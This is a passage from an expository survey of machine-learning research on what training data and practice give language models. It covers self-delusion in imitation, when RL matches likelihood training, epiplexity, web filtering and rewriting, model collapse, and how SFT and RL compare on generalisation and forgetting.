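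A model trained on these records learns that the expert opened each box half the time and always found the prize. As predictions about the expert, both are correct. Now the model has to choose. It picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, whichever box it picked. The position of the prize is a hidden common cause: it determined both the expert's choice and the result, so the expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was. The model's choice is no such evidence. Causal theory marks the difference with the symbol "do", which stands for an action that somebody sets without the usual causes:

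> P(prize | the expert opened box 1) = 1
>
> P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

More records would not correct the mistake, since every one of them ends with a prize. A learner that opened boxes itself would find a frog half the time, and a few attempts would be enough to show that it did not know where the prize was. In this example, then, no amount of watching the expert can replace practising.

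The error gets worse over a longer task. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines. The best paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knew the best machine and chose it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the model chooses machine 3 and treats that choice as if the expert had made it. The odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, are multiplied by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best even though it paid nothing. In one run of 20 rounds, the model chose machine 3 nineteen times, although machine 1 was the best. When the model updated only on the payouts and not on its own choices, it tried several machines and came to favour the best one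 in all three reported runs.

A language model can fall into what Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion whenever it treats its own earlier output as if somebody better informed had written it. A model that hasn't been given a restaurant's menu may output that the restaurant serves cheeseburgers, and then treat that sentence as evidence that it does. Experts write confidently because they know the answers, so a model that imitates their confidence but lacks their knowledge may state a falsehood and then build on it. Retraining a model on a web corpus full of its own output would reinforce its mistakes in the same way.

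The effect is small when the rest of the data reveals the hidden cause. Both chess players see the whole board, so a game record hides less than the boxes do, but it does hide how strong the players are. A model trained on games by players of every level could treat its own blunder as evidence that the player is weak, and keep playing weakly.

Ortega and colleagues solve this by letting the learner act and having an expert who knows the hidden fact say what they would have done next. This resembles DAgger, but its purpose is to correct the bias from a hidden cause, which remains however well the learner predicts the expert, whereas DAgger matters less as those predictions improve. They concluded that recorded demonstrations alone cannot in general train a system to act like the expert without assumptions about what the hidden causes might be.

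Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, replied that recorded data can still teach a system how to find out what it doesn't know. Their expert faces five variables whose effects on one another change from one episode to the next. It sets each variable in turn, observes the others, and then uses the results to maximize one chosen variable. The expert receives no secret information, so the record contains everything it relied on. A learner that copies the whole procedure can run the same tests on a new set of variables and use its own results.

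Variable D never affected variable E in the training episodes, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test episodes. The learner, which had trained only by imitation, still discovered the connection and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the best possible ones more often than those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value. Follow-up tests showed that watching the new variables was not enough and the learner had to be able to intervene at test time.

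Explanations helped too. Lampinen and colleagues trained learners on scenes where the correct object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so nothing in the scenes or rewards showed which of these mattered. Learners that also had to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape when the unique colour, shape and texture belonged to different objects. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, could also learn an experimenting strategy from four examples and apply it to a feature that had not mattered in any of them, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

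These problems were small and tidy, and Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning. Their result still narrows what a learner must get from its own experience. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging describe many tests run by other people, and the results are still experimental data when a model reads them. A model can learn from such text how to run tests, but not the outcome of a test that nobody has run, so it still has to act when it meets something new.

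### When reinforcement learning and likelihood training coincide

In the cases so far, the learner's actions have brought new answers from an expert or new results from the world. Developers also use RL when the scores come from a model of human preferences trained on a fixed set of judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RL should help in this case. Their data are pairs of answers to the same request, each labelled with the one people preferred. A developer can train the language model on the pairs directly, making the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones. Or the developer can use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then run RL on the language model's own answers. The second method takes more steps and adds no human judgements.

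They prove that, under idealised conditions, both routes end at the same model. The reward model and the language model must be able to express exactly the same preferences, and both kinds of training must find the best solution. Let P(y) be the probability that the directly trained model gives to an answer y. The best reward model is then r(y) = log P(y). RL, with a term added to keep the answers varied, gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward:

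> e^r(y) = e^(log P(y)) = P(y)

RL has reproduced the model that direct training would have found. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for training that penalises drift from the starting model. They also show that one version of a method that contrasts demonstrations with the learner's own samples makes exactly the same average update as SFT. Sampling from the learner adds nothing in that version because the samples aren't scored as good or bad.

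The theorem applies to practice scored by a judge that was trained only on the same examples as the learner. It does not cover program tests or chess results that evaluate each new attempt. Each such score adds information that the original data lacked, so the equivalence is not an objection to the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton want.

Even there, RL did better in experiments by Swamy and colleagues, who trained language models to summarise posts. Both routes used the same human preferences, starting model and optimisation method. For the RL route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the language model trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the summaries and consistently preferred those from the RL route. Extra training steps did not account for the difference, and nearly tripling the number of posts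 used in practice barely improved the result.

The explanation their tests did not rule out is that checking is easier than generating. In their example of a maze, checking a path requires knowing only that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while walking the maze from anywhere requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A few examples can therefore be enough to learn to check a path but not to walk the maze. If the reward model finds a simple rule for what people like, RL only has to search among models that do well by some simple rule, whereas direct training searches among all the models the network could represent. This narrower search lets RL learn more from the same data.

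If this explanation is right, RL should lose its advantage when checking is no easier than generating, and Swamy and colleagues constructed two such cases. In one, the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, and RL gained about one percentage point at most. In the other, the score counted how many words of a human's reference summary appeared in the right order. A checker for this score has to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it down, so RL brought no improvement. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries ranked them about as well as one of the same size, as one would expect if judging summaries is a simple skill.

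With unlimited preference data the gap should close, because the examples would show what to write in every case. In their experiments the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as they added data, and they think this is because summarisation needs far more judgements than they had. All of this evidence comes from one writing task. If the explanation holds generally, the amount of instruction data needed to replace practice depends on how much easier it is to recognise success than to achieve it. That difference should be large for a task like chess, where learning to force checkmate takes years even though it can be defined in a sentence.

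### What computation adds to data

Swamy and colleagues' puzzle is a case of a more general one. A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to imply that generated data are useless. Let W be something one wants to know, X the data one has, and Y anything computed from X without further access to W. Then:

> I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a newspaper archive contains no clue to who won a match, no rewriting of the archive will reveal the winner. Synthetic text is Y in this formula, so it can't contain more information about the world than the model and documents used to generate it.

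Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that AlphaZero started from the short rules of chess and ended with megabytes of learned parameters, yet gained almost no information by the usual measures. They argue that these measures assume an observer with unlimited computation, who could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone. A real learner has limited computation, so it can learn a great deal from the results of long computations.

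Their own measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. It uses the idea that a good model lets one describe data briefly. Among all programs P that run within a time limit, one finds the program that makes this total as small as possible:

> length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term, the epiplexity, is the size of the best model. The second, the time-bounded entropy, is what remains unpredictable even with that model. A string that repeats 01 scores low on both, since a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Random digits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing to learn. In practice, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network and estimate epiplexity roughly by adding up how far its prediction error on each training token exceeds its final error. If the error on four successive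 tokens were 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits (invented numbers), the estimate would be (5 − 2) + (3 − 2) = 4 bits.

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata. In these, each cell in a row is on or off, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, and all are very short. They trained language models to predict the state of a random row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

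| Rule | Behaviour | Prediction error in training | Left unpredictable | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular, repeating | Soon reaches its lowest level | Little | Little |
| 30 | Looks random | Does not fall | Nearly everything | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Falls slowly and keeps falling | A moderate amount | A lot |

The three datasets took the same amount of computation to generate, but only the one from rule 54 contained much for the models to learn. Synthetic data therefore varies too much to replace human data at one fixed ratio. Finzi and colleagues suggest avoiding transformations that are easy to undo, because a learner that can quickly recover the input from the output gains little from seeing both.

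The value also depends on the learner. With enough computation, a network that could work through rule 54 step by step seems to have found the short rule itself, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. A weaker learner lacked the computation to run the rule, so it had to learn more patterns. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, adds that a risk model can learn a good deal from simulated crises, but their epiplexity can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code.

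Even the order of information within a training record matters. One model was trained on Lichess games recorded as the moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. Working out the position from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, but working out the moves from the final position requires a grasp of how such positions arise. The position-first model made larger prediction errors and had higher epiplexity, except at small amounts of computation, where the two formats hardly differed. After further training, both models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first model was clearly better at judging which side stood better and by how much. This comparison isolates format more cleanly than most because the games, their producers and the learner's passive role all stay the same. It also shows that a model with higher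 prediction error can be more useful.

Finzi and colleagues use Sutskever's murder mystery to argue that a reader may need abilities that the author did not. The author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, while the reader has to work out the murderer from the clues, which is often much harder. To test this, they generated sequences of eight symbols from tables of the probability that one symbol would follow another, and showed the model only part of the table. The program that produced the sequences only looked up probabilities, but the model learned both to use the part of the table it could see and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was highest when some of the table was missing, because the model then needed both skills.

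This weakens the argument that a system trained to predict human text can learn only what the people who wrote it could do. It does not show that the system will learn extra skills whenever they would help. In another of Finzi and colleagues' tests, the model had to infer missing bits from the output of rule 30, and the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of missing bits. Some facts that would help a model predict a text would therefore take too much computation to infer.

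Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns from data, though Finzi and colleagues stress that none of that structure need be relevant to a given task. It is still a better guide than the number of bytes, which LeCun used to compare a child's visual input with a text corpus. When Finzi and colleagues compared equal numbers of tokens from three kinds of data, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was detail that the model could not predict, such as exact pixel values.

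None of this contradicts the data processing inequality. Computation can derive what the data already imply, so a program with the rules of chess can generate any number of useful lessons without further human input. But computation can't supply an observation that nobody has made. Generated text could replace a lot of practice in chess or mathematics, where the rules determine the results, but a person or the learner itself still has to test a new drug or an unfamiliar machine.

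## Pretraining experiments that swap web text for filtered, rewritten or instruction text

Pretraining is a convenient stage for testing whether one kind of text can replace another, because researchers can train two copies of a model on the same number of tokens and change only the text. They have tried filtered web pages, pages rewritten by a model, and pages that a model turned into questions with answers. Some researchers measure prediction error on new text (the average of −log P over its tokens, so lower is better), and others measure accuracy on benchmark questions. The text that does best on one measure sometimes doesn't do best on the other.

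### How a filter selects web pages

Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam, menus and product listings. Developers have filtered it since at least GPT-3 in 2020. Two filtered corpora from 2024, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, became standard points of comparison. FineWeb-Edu relies on a language model's 0-to-5 grades of how educational pages are.

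Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the more common method, which needs no grades. The developer picks a small set of good documents, such as clear answers from a question forum, and an equal number of random web pages. A small network turns each document into a list of a few hundred numbers, and a simple classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from those numbers. It then scores every page in the corpus, and the developer keeps the top few percent. A perfect classifier would give page x the score:

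> s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

p_good(x) is how common pages like x are in the good set, and p_web(x) is how common they are in the corpus. Suppose (with invented numbers) that recipes make up 2 percent of both, while geometry lessons make up 1 percent of the good set and 0.1 percent of the corpus. Recipes score 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5 and geometry lessons score 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. The filter scores geometry lessons higher, even though recipes are more common in the good set, because the score also falls as a type of page becomes more common in the corpus.

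When Nait Saada and colleagues made the filter stricter, models with 350 million parameters usually answered more science questions correctly, but past some point they became worse at predicting the good text the filter was trained to recognise. In another test, the researchers used a filter to build a "good" corpus large enough to train on without repetition. A model trained on that corpus scored 50.1 percent. They then trained a second filter to recognise the corpus, and a model trained on the top 1 percent of web pages it selected scored 53.8 percent. The benefit of filtering seems to come more from removing bad pages than from imitating good ones.

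Filtering web text produces large gains at equal token counts. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. Across 12 benchmarks, the average score was 8.8 for models trained on pages with low educational grades, 11.8 for those trained on pages with high grades, and 13.8 for those trained on DCLM-Baseline. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports a similar advantage for filtered text over randomly sampled web text on eight tasks, with models trained on 172 billion tokens.

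### When the discarded pages become useful

DCLM-Baseline's strict filter keeps only about 1 percent of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens, which is less than a very large model could use. A developer with enough compute to train on more has to repeat that text or add lower-quality text.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared filtered and unfiltered web text at a small scale. They ran a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl through five filters, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They then trained models of several sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as was useful. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters however long it trained. But at 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually did better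 than those trained on any filtered version. The test texts included educational pages and model-written textbooks, so the unfiltered sample had made these models better at predicting even clean text. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which might have been an unfair handicap, but models trained on its output still did worse when that set was enlarged to 100 million tokens.

This comparison fixes the supply of raw pages, while the earlier ones fix the number of training tokens and avoid repetition, so both results can be right. Training once on a good page helps more than training once on a bad one, but the tenth repetition of the good page may help less than the first use of a bad page.

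Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk documents. Those with their words in random order eventually improved the model with 330 million parameters, except at the largest amount, eight times the original sample, where the model had not caught up when training stopped. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". Random strings of letters did little harm to the larger models, presumably because they are easy to tell apart from real text. Plausible falsehoods should be worse, since a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will probably learn it. But among Common Crawl pages related to questions in four exam subjects, Mohri and colleagues found at least ten times as many that supported the correct answer as contradicted it.

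Unfiltered text outperforms filtered text only after a great deal of computation. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass over the sample of 670 million tokens to reach that point, but ten passes over a sample of 10 billion. Extrapolating to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far. Filtering is therefore still worthwhile at present amounts of computation, although it discards some useful information that the kept pages lack.

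### Rewriting the pages

A developer can also keep a web page and have a model rewrite it. Microsoft's phi models made model-written data popular in 2023, when small models trained partly on model-written textbooks beat much larger ones. But these textbooks differ from web pages in content, format and producer, so the phi results could not show which difference mattered.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of rewriting by training more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model rephrased the content of web pages as encyclopaedia articles or as questions and answers. In the second, the same model used a page only to outline a ten-chapter textbook and then wrote each chapter from the outline, so most of the content came from the model.

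Even rephrasing can damage content. One source page advertised a cooling part for old Porsches with twice the cooling area of the original. In the question-and-answer version, one question is about the original part's cooling area, and the answer is that it has 100 percent more than the original part, which confuses the two parts.

Kang and colleagues measured prediction error on 14 kinds of English text, including books, legal documents and film subtitles, and on Wikipedia articles.

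| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages alone | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same error with 5 to 10 times less training, at larger budgets |
| Textbooks alone | Notably higher error |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Higher error |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Lower error after about 20 billion tokens |

Rephrased pages and web pages did about equally well alone, but a mixture of the two did far better than either. If they were substitutes at a steady rate, the mixture would have done about as well as each did alone. This is the clearest case of complements in the evidence on training text. A developer who tested only the pure corpora would wrongly conclude that rephrasing is a waste of money.

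It is more certain that rephrasing web text speeds up training than by how much. Kang and colleagues extrapolated their curves to trillions of tokens. Their web text was also unfiltered, so filtering might provide some of the same benefit as rephrasing. Their fits suggest that larger models tolerate a high share of rewritten text less well than smaller ones.

Niklaus and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered web text. They had a small model rewrite highly graded pages in four teaching formats, then trained on the rewrites alone or on an equal mix of rewrites and unrewritten highly graded pages. Training on the unrewritten pages alone gave a score of 11.8.

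| Format | Rewritten text alone | Average of the two pure scores | Actual mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 12.3 | 12.1 | 14.3 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Table with a question | 13.7 | 12.8 | 14.8 |
| Worked maths problem | 15.2 | 13.5 | 15.3 |

Every mixture scored about two points above the average of its components. However, the mixture of web text and maths problems was no better than the rewritten text alone, given the variation between training runs. Web text could therefore replace half of the maths problems without loss, but it did little to improve the results.

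### What rewritten text lacks and what it adds

Rewriting web text narrows its language. Kang and colleagues found that rewritten corpora contained slightly fewer distinct words than Common Crawl, and that models made large errors on test words missing from their training text. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on rewritten text did worse on everyday situations and physical common sense, and adding web pages recovered much of the loss. People writing stories or complaints mention that wet floors are slippery, but a model tends to drop such remarks when it turns a page into a table.

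Coverage does not fully explain the results. Common Crawl's word frequencies were the closest to those of Kang and colleagues' test texts, yet training on Common Crawl alone did not give the lowest error. The rewritten text must have helped in some other way, and there are several possible explanations.

Rewritten text may help because it contains knowledge from the model that rewrote it. If this were the main benefit, stronger rewriters should produce better training text. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriter with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better and sometimes worse. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, a rewriter with only about one billion parameters gave most of the benefit. The rewriter that followed instructions most reliably wasn't the best either. One model followed the instructions for maths problems every time but began 7,619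 of 10,000 outputs with the same word. Another gave a complete solution only 68 percent of the time, but its outputs varied more and trained a better model.

Another candidate is density, meaning more information per token. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of using 10 billion tokens of good web text in a training run of 20 billion. They work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation, and were presenting its product, BeyondWeb. Repeating the web text gave 45.5 percent on 14 benchmarks. Replacing the repeat with plain summaries gave 46.7, and replacing it with model-written textbooks gave 47.1. Summaries, which take their content from the page, therefore provided most of the small gain that textbooks did. BeyondWeb, which rewrites pages in many styles, reached 50.4.

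The company's headline result is that a model with 8 billion parameters needed 7.7 times fewer tokens when trained on BeyondWeb to match the accuracy of one trained on ordinary web text. However, the ordinary text was barely curated, while BeyondWeb started from carefully selected pages. The factor was 2.7 against a strong rival set of rewritten pages, which is the fairer measure of the rewriting method.

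Format is a third possible explanation. Benchmarks consist of questions, so text full of questions may simply prepare a model for the test. Maini and colleagues tried to isolate this effect by raising the share of natural conversational pages, such as support forums, from about 4 percent to 50 percent. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, so conversational style on its own explains little. But Niklaus and colleagues found their largest gains on reading comprehension, where the test resembles the rewritten text, and they warn against treating those gains as evidence of better data in general. This resemblance may also explain why they found that 60 to 80 percent rewritten text worked best on benchmarks, while Kang and colleagues, who measured prediction error, found that about 30 percent worked best.

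### How much fresh text a rewording replaces

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of format by testing on ordinary web text. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on a fixed set of 200 million tokens of web pages for as long as training helped. They then had a larger outside model reword each page up to 32 times and mixed the rewordings with the originals. Prediction error on new web pages fell from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimated that matching this without rewordings would have taken 1.48 times as much real text.

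This gives an exchange rate. A rewording averaged 708 tokens and an original page 1,243, so 32 rewordings of every page came to about 18 times the original stock. They did the work of 0.48 times the original stock:

> value of one reworded token ≈ 0.48 / 18 ≈ 0.03 fresh tokens

That is the average over all 32 rewordings, and the first few were worth much more. The curve was nearly flat at 32, so further rewordings would have added almost nothing. A developer who has computing power but no more text may still accept this poor rate.

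The benefit of adding rewordings also depended on how they were arranged. When Kim and colleagues joined all the rewordings of a page into one long document with the original at the end, the benefit rose from the equivalent of having 1.48 times as much real text to 1.64 times. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting model-written explanations of how each piece led to the next raised it to 1.80 times. They suspect that predicting the detailed original from its vaguer rewordings helps, much as Finzi and colleagues' chess model gained from working out the moves from the final position.

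The outside model was far stronger than the learner, so its explanations probably contained some of its own knowledge. However, Kim and colleagues found that the benefit grew when they made the learner five times larger, which would be surprising if the learner were only closing the gap with the outside model.

### Turning documents into instructions

*FineInstructions*, the question-and-answer experiment from the first section, replaced ordinary documents altogether. Patel and colleagues began with about 18 million real queries from chat logs, forums and search engines. A small model turned these into templates by replacing the specific parts of each query with descriptions. A question about the effects of one illness, for example, became "what effects does <a medical or psychological condition> have?" A second model matched each document to templates for questions that could be answered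 from its text. It represented each document both as a whole and in five overlapping regions, so that a long page could yield questions about its middle as well as its opening.

A third model filled in the template and marked the passages that answered it, and a program copied those passages out of the document. The pipeline turned one mailing-list argument about how often a person with diabetes should floss into the question "what effects does diabetes have?" and an answer about gum disease and dry mouth, with the original spelling mistakes. A judge model then scored each pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs that scored at least 4 went into the corpus. About three pairs together had as many tokens as an average document.

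The comparison used models with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The rise from 24 to 33 percent mentioned earlier was on MixEval, a collection of questions from other benchmarks, and scores on its parts changed very differently.

| Part of MixEval | What it mainly requires | Original documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reasoning about a supplied passage | 13.6 | 38.0 |
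| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 20.4 | 20.9 |

The new format made the model better at using a passage and answering exam questions, but hardly changed how many facts it could recall. This is a reason to doubt that the model gained much more knowledge from the same documents. The document-trained model also scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options on the exam, so it may have stored answers that it had not learned to select.

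Developers normally deal with that problem in post-training. The document-trained model had no instruction tuning, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap a short round of supervised fine-tuning would close. If fine-tuning closed most of the gap, the main benefit would be starting post-training earlier. The advantage persisted in 7-billion-parameter models, where the MixEval score rose from 33.0 to 42.6, although scores on a test of open-ended requests were about equal.

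A model with 70 billion parameters also contributed to the data by producing the examples that taught the smaller models to write templates and answers. Copying most of each answer from the document limited how much of the larger model's knowledge could enter the data, but that model still influenced the choice of questions and of the passages that answered them. The judge's filtering is a less likely explanation for the results, because the MixEval score was 33.3 without it. Other language models graded the test answers, and they may favour answers in a familiar style. The corpus would be a poor replacement for web text in a general-purpose model, because the model trained on it is probably worse at predicting ordinary text and saw little mathematics or code, which made up 0.6 and 0.25 percent of the instructions.

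### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

Rewording text might help a model learn facts, even though it adds none, by presenting them in a different order. Suppose a corpus mentions an invented chemist once, in the sentence "Marta Lind, born in Bergen, discovered the compound in 1931." Training raises the probability of "Bergen" after "Marta Lind, born in". It does not directly train the model to produce "Marta Lind" after a question about who discovered the compound, because her name comes before that information in the sentence, so a model could reproduce the whole sentence and still fail to answer the question.

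Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied the difference between storing and extracting knowledge in 2023, using a toy corpus of biographies. Maini and colleagues note that rewriting the biographies during pretraining improved the model's performance. When a fact is worded in several ways, it follows different openings, so the model is more likely to connect it with the person instead of with one particular string of words.

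Later evidence supports this, though the most direct result concerns one narrow task. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Suhas Kotha, Ludwig Schmidt and Tatsunori Hashimoto in which Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, improved on a test of facts from a limited set of documents by training on its own rewordings of those documents. No stronger model was involved, so the gain could not have come from knowledge supplied by one. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the facts were already in the documents.

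Patel and colleagues' results may fit the same pattern. The question format raised the TriviaQA score from 3.2 to 13.2 on their smaller corpus (23 billion tokens, used for four epochs) but made almost no difference on the corpus of 300 billion tokens. A large corpus probably already contains well-known facts in many wordings. If that is the explanation, rewriting would be most useful for rare facts and private documents.

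### Training on model output again and again

Rewriting becomes riskier if each new model learns from the output of the last. Suppose that a phrase occurs in one document in 1,000, and that a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If the next model trains on 1,000 documents sampled from the first, the chance that none of them contains the phrase is:

> 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Once the phrase has disappeared, no later model can recover it from its predecessor's output. Real models also overproduce common phrases and make mistakes that their successors copy, so they should lose rare phrases faster. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave a formal account of this decline in 2023 and called it model collapse.

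Keeping the original human text in every round of training prevents rare phrases from disappearing from the data, whatever the models produce. Niklaus and colleagues give this as a reason for mixing web pages with rewritten ones. Rephrasing by itself also helps, because the model starts from a real page instead of generating a typical one from scratch.

In 2024, according to Kang and colleagues, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1 percent of synthetic text could cause collapse in a small model trained on children's stories. Kang and colleagues' much larger experiments contradict this as a general rule. Mixtures with rephrased pages beat web text, and the fitted curves predict that they would stay ahead with unlimited data and model size. Training on textbooks that a model wrote mostly from its own knowledge did cause some of the predicted damage, particularly at small budgets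 and when textbooks made up a large share of the mixture.

Kim and colleagues tested a purer form of self-training by training a model on text freely generated by an earlier model with the same design and training data. This improved a single model. But when they averaged the predictions of many such models, the error levelled off at 3.32, compared with 3.31 when they averaged ordinary models, so the generated text gave no benefit beyond what averaging already provided. With rewordings of real pages, the limit was at least 0.12 lower.

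All of these experiments cover one round of training on model output, while the theory of collapse is mainly about many rounds. One round of rephrasing is evidently safe at the scales tested. Keeping the human text ought to protect later rounds too, but developers can only do that if they know which text is human. Mohri and colleagues used pages from before 2023, when little of the web was model-written. A developer who collects new pages today cannot easily separate human text from model-written text, and may unintentionally be training on the output of several earlier rounds.

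## Experiments comparing imitation with reinforcement learning

Once a model can attempt tasks, a developer can train it on more worked answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or let it practise with reinforcement learning (RL). Early comparisons suggested that models learn something from practice that they can't learn from worked answers. In later comparisons, SFT closed most of the gap, but usually by using answers from a model that had already practised with RL.

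### The claim that SFT memorises

In the best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a visual navigation task and a card game called General Points. In the game, the model sees four cards and must combine their values to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule.

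Suppose the cards are a jack, a 2, a 5 and a 7. Under the training rule a jack counts as 10, so 10 + 2 + 5 + 7 = 24 is a correct answer. Under the test rule it counts as 11, so the same sum comes to 25, and a correct answer is 11 × 2 + 7 − 5 = 24. A model can adapt to this change if it has learned to read the rule, but not if it has learned that a jack is worth 10.

Chu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made models perform worse when the rules of a task changed, while reinforcement learning (RL) made them perform better. RL also improved the models' ability to recognise the cards in pictures, even though the score depended on the final answer. However, they ran RL only after a round of SFT, which the models needed to give answers in a stable format. The experiment therefore supports using RL after SFT, but provides little evidence on whether RL can replace it.

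### One step of practice

Most of these comparisons use GRPO, the group-scoring algorithm described earlier, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It turns the score rᵢ of each attempt i into an advantage:

> advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

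> correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
>
> wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The update makes every token in the two correct attempts more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and every token in the six wrong attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.58. All tokens in an attempt get the same weight, so nine good steps before a mistake become less likely along with the mistake. This harm is reduced because good steps also appear in correct attempts, where the update makes them more likely. The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight. If seven of the eight attempts had been correct, each of those would have had a weight of +0.38 and the single failure −2.65. A further rule limits how much one batch of attempts can change the probability of any token.

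Older algorithms train a second network to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO uses the average score of a group of attempts instead, so developers often sample many more attempts per task, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The model learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores, so GRPO in effect skips tasks that are much too easy or too hard. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that handle both images and text, and attributes part of RL's advantage to this implicit selection of medium-difficulty tasks. It proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap. But SFT also differs from GRPO in giving every token of every supplied answer the same weight and never penalizing an answer, and any of these differences could explain a difference in results.

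### What models forget

Training on a new task can damage old skills, but RL does much less damage than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. Because forgetting depends on settings such as the size of each update, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on older tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

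Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in two other sets of models. The SFT answers came from a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues kept only the correct ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, in percentage points:

| New task | Gain with SFT | Average loss elsewhere | Gain with RL | Average loss elsewhere |
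|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a small improvement. SFT taught the model to follow instructions better than RL did, but it caused a much larger loss of older skills. The averages for older skills include two tests of safe behaviour, so a developer who teaches a model arithmetic may also weaken its refusals. Before training, the model's chat answers won 41.6 percent of comparisons with GPT-4's. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles they won almost none, while after RL on the same puzzles they won 42.0 percent.

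### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for something that would predict how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. The best predictor was how far its answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

> KL = average over tasks x of: sum over answers y of P₀(y | x) × log( P₀(y | x) / P(y | x) )

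P₀ is the original model and P is the trained one. The divergence is zero if both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model gives less probability to answers that the original would have given. Measuring it requires no data from the older tasks.

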